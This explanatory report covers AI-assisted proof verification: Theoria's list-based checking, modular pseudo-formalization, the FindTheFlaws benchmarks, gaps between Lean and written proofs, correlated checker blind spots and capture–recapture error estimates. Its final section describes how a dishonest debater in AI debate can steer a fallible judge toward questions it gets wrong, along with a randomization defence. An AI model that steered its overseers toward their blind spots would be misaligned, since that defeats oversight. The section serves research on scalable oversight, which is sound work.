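Two definitions can also differ only in whether they say "every" or "at least one". In one book that Nie's team formalized, a definition requires every complement of a certain subgroup to have some property, while the definition in another book requires only that at least one complement has it. (A complement is a second subgroup that, together with the first, generates the whole group and overlaps with it only in the identity.) The two definitions agree, but only because a separate theorem shows that all the complements have the same structure and position in the group.

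When an argument works piece by piece, the author should state what the pieces have to agree on and prove, as a separate claim, that they do agree. This can be a lot of work, since ten pieces can overlap in up to 45 pairs.

Comparing an answer with the original question can also be hard, because the question's wording may not match what people meant. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem is whether they can "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can, using an outside force constructed for the purpose. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official wording allows such a force, but that most experts had in mind a fluid without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. OpenAI's proof therefore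 answers the question as written but leaves open the version most experts care about.

Checking empirical work involves examining the raw data as well as getting it. Green had LaCour's file but never compared it with another survey, and Carlisle found the copied segments in one trial's data only after sorting the spreadsheet.

### Checking one change at a time

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that applies several of these checks to solutions written in ordinary language. An AI model rewrites the solution as a series of lists, each showing what the argument has established so far. Every step from one list to the next must be justified by a known result, a calculation or a fact stated in the problem. Other models then check whether the justification accounts for every change between the two lists.

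Suppose a solution goes from *x*² = 3*x* to *x* = 3 and labels the step a calculation. Dividing by *x* is allowed only if *x* is not zero, and nothing on the first list rules out *x* = 0, so the judge should reject the step. Someone reading the whole solution might accept the step because 3 satisfies the equation.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 95 machine-written proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. They compared it with a single overall judgement of each proof. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search.

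| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nearly all the improvement came from unsupported premises, which fits the theory behind the system. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that a checker can miss an error either because the format does not show it or because the judge overlooks it when it is there to see:

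P(miss) = P(not shown) + P(shown) × P(judge overlooks it | shown).

If the format hides 20% of errors and the judge overlooks 10% of the rest, the miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. Reducing the hidden share to 2% lowers the miss rate to about 12% without improving the judge. Rewriting a proof as lists makes unstated assumptions visible, but wrong sums and misapplied theorems are already visible in ordinary prose. To catch a misapplied theorem, the judge still has to know whether the theorem's conditions hold.

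Theoria did less well on errors that nobody had planted. On 185 difficult exam questions, it certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. When two AI models each gave every answer an overall score, 97 and 98 of their top 105 answers were correct. Theoria declined to certify the other 80 answers, although 58 of the solver's original answers to those questions were correct. It is much better at finding one common kind of planted error, but it has not proved better at choosing which answers to trust.

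The system also has difficulty with some altered questions and definitions. If the first list says "at least" where the problem says "at most", every later step can still be correct. One of the judges compares the first list with the problem, but subtle misreadings can get through. A word can also change meaning gradually over several steps without any step looking wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski did not test the system against a prover trained to fool it.

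### Papers whose authors later found errors

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on real research papers. Their method rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A model checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another model then decides which of the first model's objections matter.

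In one example, an AI-written solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The model detected the difference when the two statements were next to each other in one module.

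The team built a test from preprints whose authors had posted a corrected version and said which result was wrong. The test contains 109 errors from 100 papers. Some did not affect the main results, but in one case the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. These errors are more realistic than planted ones, although the collection includes only mistakes that someone eventually noticed and reported.

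After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, the modules had helped the new method find more of the errors than ordinary AI judging did, but both still missed roughly 40%. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The team then tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 of the AI-written answers from First Proof's second round. Referees had identified 24 errors in these answers. One run with modules found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for ordinary judging. With both methods, about three-quarters of the objections matched a referee's. Both methods also compared the statement being proved with the original problem before looking at the steps, which would catch some answers that altered the question.

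### Naming the error

A checker can correctly reject an argument for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested separately whether a checker could tell that a solution was flawed and whether it could say what was wrong. Its five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions, with expert assessments of the reasoning, in subjects including medicine, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

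On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models tested at recognising flawed solutions, but much worse at identifying the flaw. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores provide little evidence about current models. The gap between the two skills matters more than the scores, because an author who receives the right verdict with the wrong explanation may change a correct step.

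One dataset contains GPT-4's answers to medical questions chosen because the model mostly got them wrong. The clinician who served as a baseline also struggled, recognising only 44% of the 160 flawed answers as flawed.

Another test supports the earlier suggestion that experts are more likely to miss faulty reasoning when its conclusion is true. Experts judged explanations of whether a program worked. They named the same problem as the reference answer in 60% of cases where the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26% where the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts may simply disagree about which fault to name when the verdict is right.

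Some of the flaws were ordinary mistakes. Others came from models that the team had asked to introduce an error, and experts often made the result more subtle. The datasets can measure how well a checker handles these flaws, but none came from models trained to evade detection, and a prover trained to do so might produce different ones.

### What formalization settles

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, so reviewers don't need to check the formal proof for missed cases or misapplied lemmas. They still need to check whether the formal theorem has the same meaning as the one in the text, and whether the formal proof follows the written one.

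Nie and colleagues had an AI reviewer compare their Lean translations with the original text, because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed. In one book, the reviewer rejected 11 of the 14 sections at least once, with 16 rejections in total. It accepted every section within four rounds.

In one trial, the team translated the same ten items under different kinds of review and checked the results by hand. Six translations were correct without review, seven when the reviewer gave only a verdict, and nine when it also explained what was wrong. With an improved checklist, all ten were correct. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the point about naming errors.

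One mistranslated theorem had its conclusion among its assumptions. It was like translating "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" as "if *n* is even and *n*² is even, then *n*² is even". The agents proved it trivially, and the mistake became apparent only when they could not use the theorem in a later proof.

Collections of formal statements also contain such errors. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in one benchmark. The researchers reread every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and had an AI prover attempt the problems to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a problem by Erdős whose formal version had *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

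A correct formal statement may also cover only part of a paper. TheHigherGeometer, quoting a blog post about Lean, writes that OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its October manuscripts, but that in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything. The quoted post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's manuscripts.

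OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres is a similar case. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the accompanying papers also include the claim that there are infinitely many such spheres.

A written proof can differ from the formal one even when both reach the same conclusion. According to Quanta Magazine, the formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they do not correspond. Reed (2026) reports on the news site El-Balad that a bound in Lemma 8.6 changed from below *m* + 4 to below *m* + 5. Any number below *m* + 4 is also below *m* + 5, but the reverse may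 not hold, so these are different lemmas.

Anders Hansen, one of the critics, said his team took no position on whether the written proof was correct. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states. But readers who want to learn the method, or reuse Lemma 8.6, will rely on the written version, which the computer did not check.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The proof is about all possible texts, so a careful reader may still be able to settle what a particular lemma says.

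Proof checkers are computer programs and can have flaws. One protection is to run the finished proof through a separately written checker. Another is to compare the final theorem with a statement written independently of the project, as Nie's team did.

### Why more checkers may not help

If three checkers each miss 30% of errors and their lapses are independent, all three miss an error 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of errors lie in a shared blind spot, where every checker misses them, and that each checker still misses 30% of the others. The chance that all three miss an error is then

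0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ = 12.4%.

| Checkers | Missed by all, independent | Missed by all, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, a single checker misses 37% of errors instead of 30%, a difference that would be hard to notice in a small test. But adding more checkers can't bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

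Running the same model again can be even less useful. On the First Proof answers, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one run of ordinary judging. Barkallah and colleagues found that extra runs added almost nothing, though three runs would have found about 90% if the model's misses had been independent. Repeating the check with modules raised the share of errors found only from 66% to 71%, perhaps partly because every run used the same rewritten proof.

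Different models do not always make different mistakes either. In Saldivar and Slivinski's exam test, 30 of the 185 original answers were wrong. Theoria accepted eight of these, and the two overall judges accepted eight and seven. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all three to accept the same wrong answer about 0.5 times on average, but this happened twice. Such a small difference could be chance. The answer key could also have been wrong in these two cases, since a panel of four AI judges could not reach a consistent verdict on either answer.

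Books can share errors too. Two that Nie's team used have the letter *M* where a definition needs *H*, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. The team discovered it only after its agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition that depends on the definition.

### Estimating the errors that remain

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of errors in a text. Suppose one checker finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* errors appear on both lists. If the second checker is equally likely to find every error, the share of the first checker's errors that it also finds, *m*/*a*, should be close to the share of all errors that it finds, *b*/*N*. The total is therefore about

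*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

The table applies this to a text with 100 errors and two checkers like those in the previous example.

| | Independent lapses | Ten errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each checker | 70 | 63 |
| Found by both | 49 | 44 |
| Found by at least one | 91 | 82 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 90 |
| Estimated to remain | 9 | 8 |
| Actually remaining | 9 | 18 |

The errors in the blind spot affect none of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate leaves them out. The result looks slightly better than before, although twice as many errors remain.

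Saldivar and Slivinski's planted errors allow a test of the formula on real data, because the true total is known to be 95. Theoria caught 90, the overall judgement caught 79, and both caught 78 of the same errors, so the formula gives 90 × 79 / 78 = 91.2. Together the two methods found 91 errors and missed four, but the estimate implies that they missed almost none. If their misses had been independent, about one error would have escaped both. The two methods used the same AI model and may have shared a blind spot, although some errors may just have been harder than others. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, because both methods tend to find the easy errors.

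The estimate can also be too high. If one checker concentrates on calculations and the other on citations, their lists will overlap little even if together they have found nearly every error. Planting errors of each kind avoids both problems, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

### Judges who are wrong on an unknown fraction of questions

The UK AI Security Institute proposes assuming that the judge of an AI debate is wrong on an unknown fraction of questions, rather than always right on the final question. It aims to develop a form of debate that honest debaters can win despite these errors.

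Even a small fraction of errors by the judge can do a lot of harm, because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions and the final question is random, the judge makes a mistake in 1% of debates. But suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 200 final questions. If the judge's errors are scattered at random, there is an 87% chance that the judge gets at least one of the 200 wrong, and a debater who can recognise such a question will choose it.

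For some calculations, we can keep a debater from choosing which questions the judge answers. Suppose a judge has to multiply numbers from 0 to 100 by 7 and give the remainder on division by 101, but gets one of these 101 answers wrong. A debater who knows which one will always ask about it. Instead of asking the judge about the debater's number *x* directly, we can choose a random number *r* from 0 to 100, ask about *x* + *r* (less 101 if the sum is over 100) and about *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first, adding 101 if the result is negative. Each question is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2 in 101, whichever *x* the debater chose.

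Most questions about a research proof don't have this structure. Someone could rephrase the question at random, but a judge with a blind spot about a whole topic would probably get the rephrased versions wrong too.
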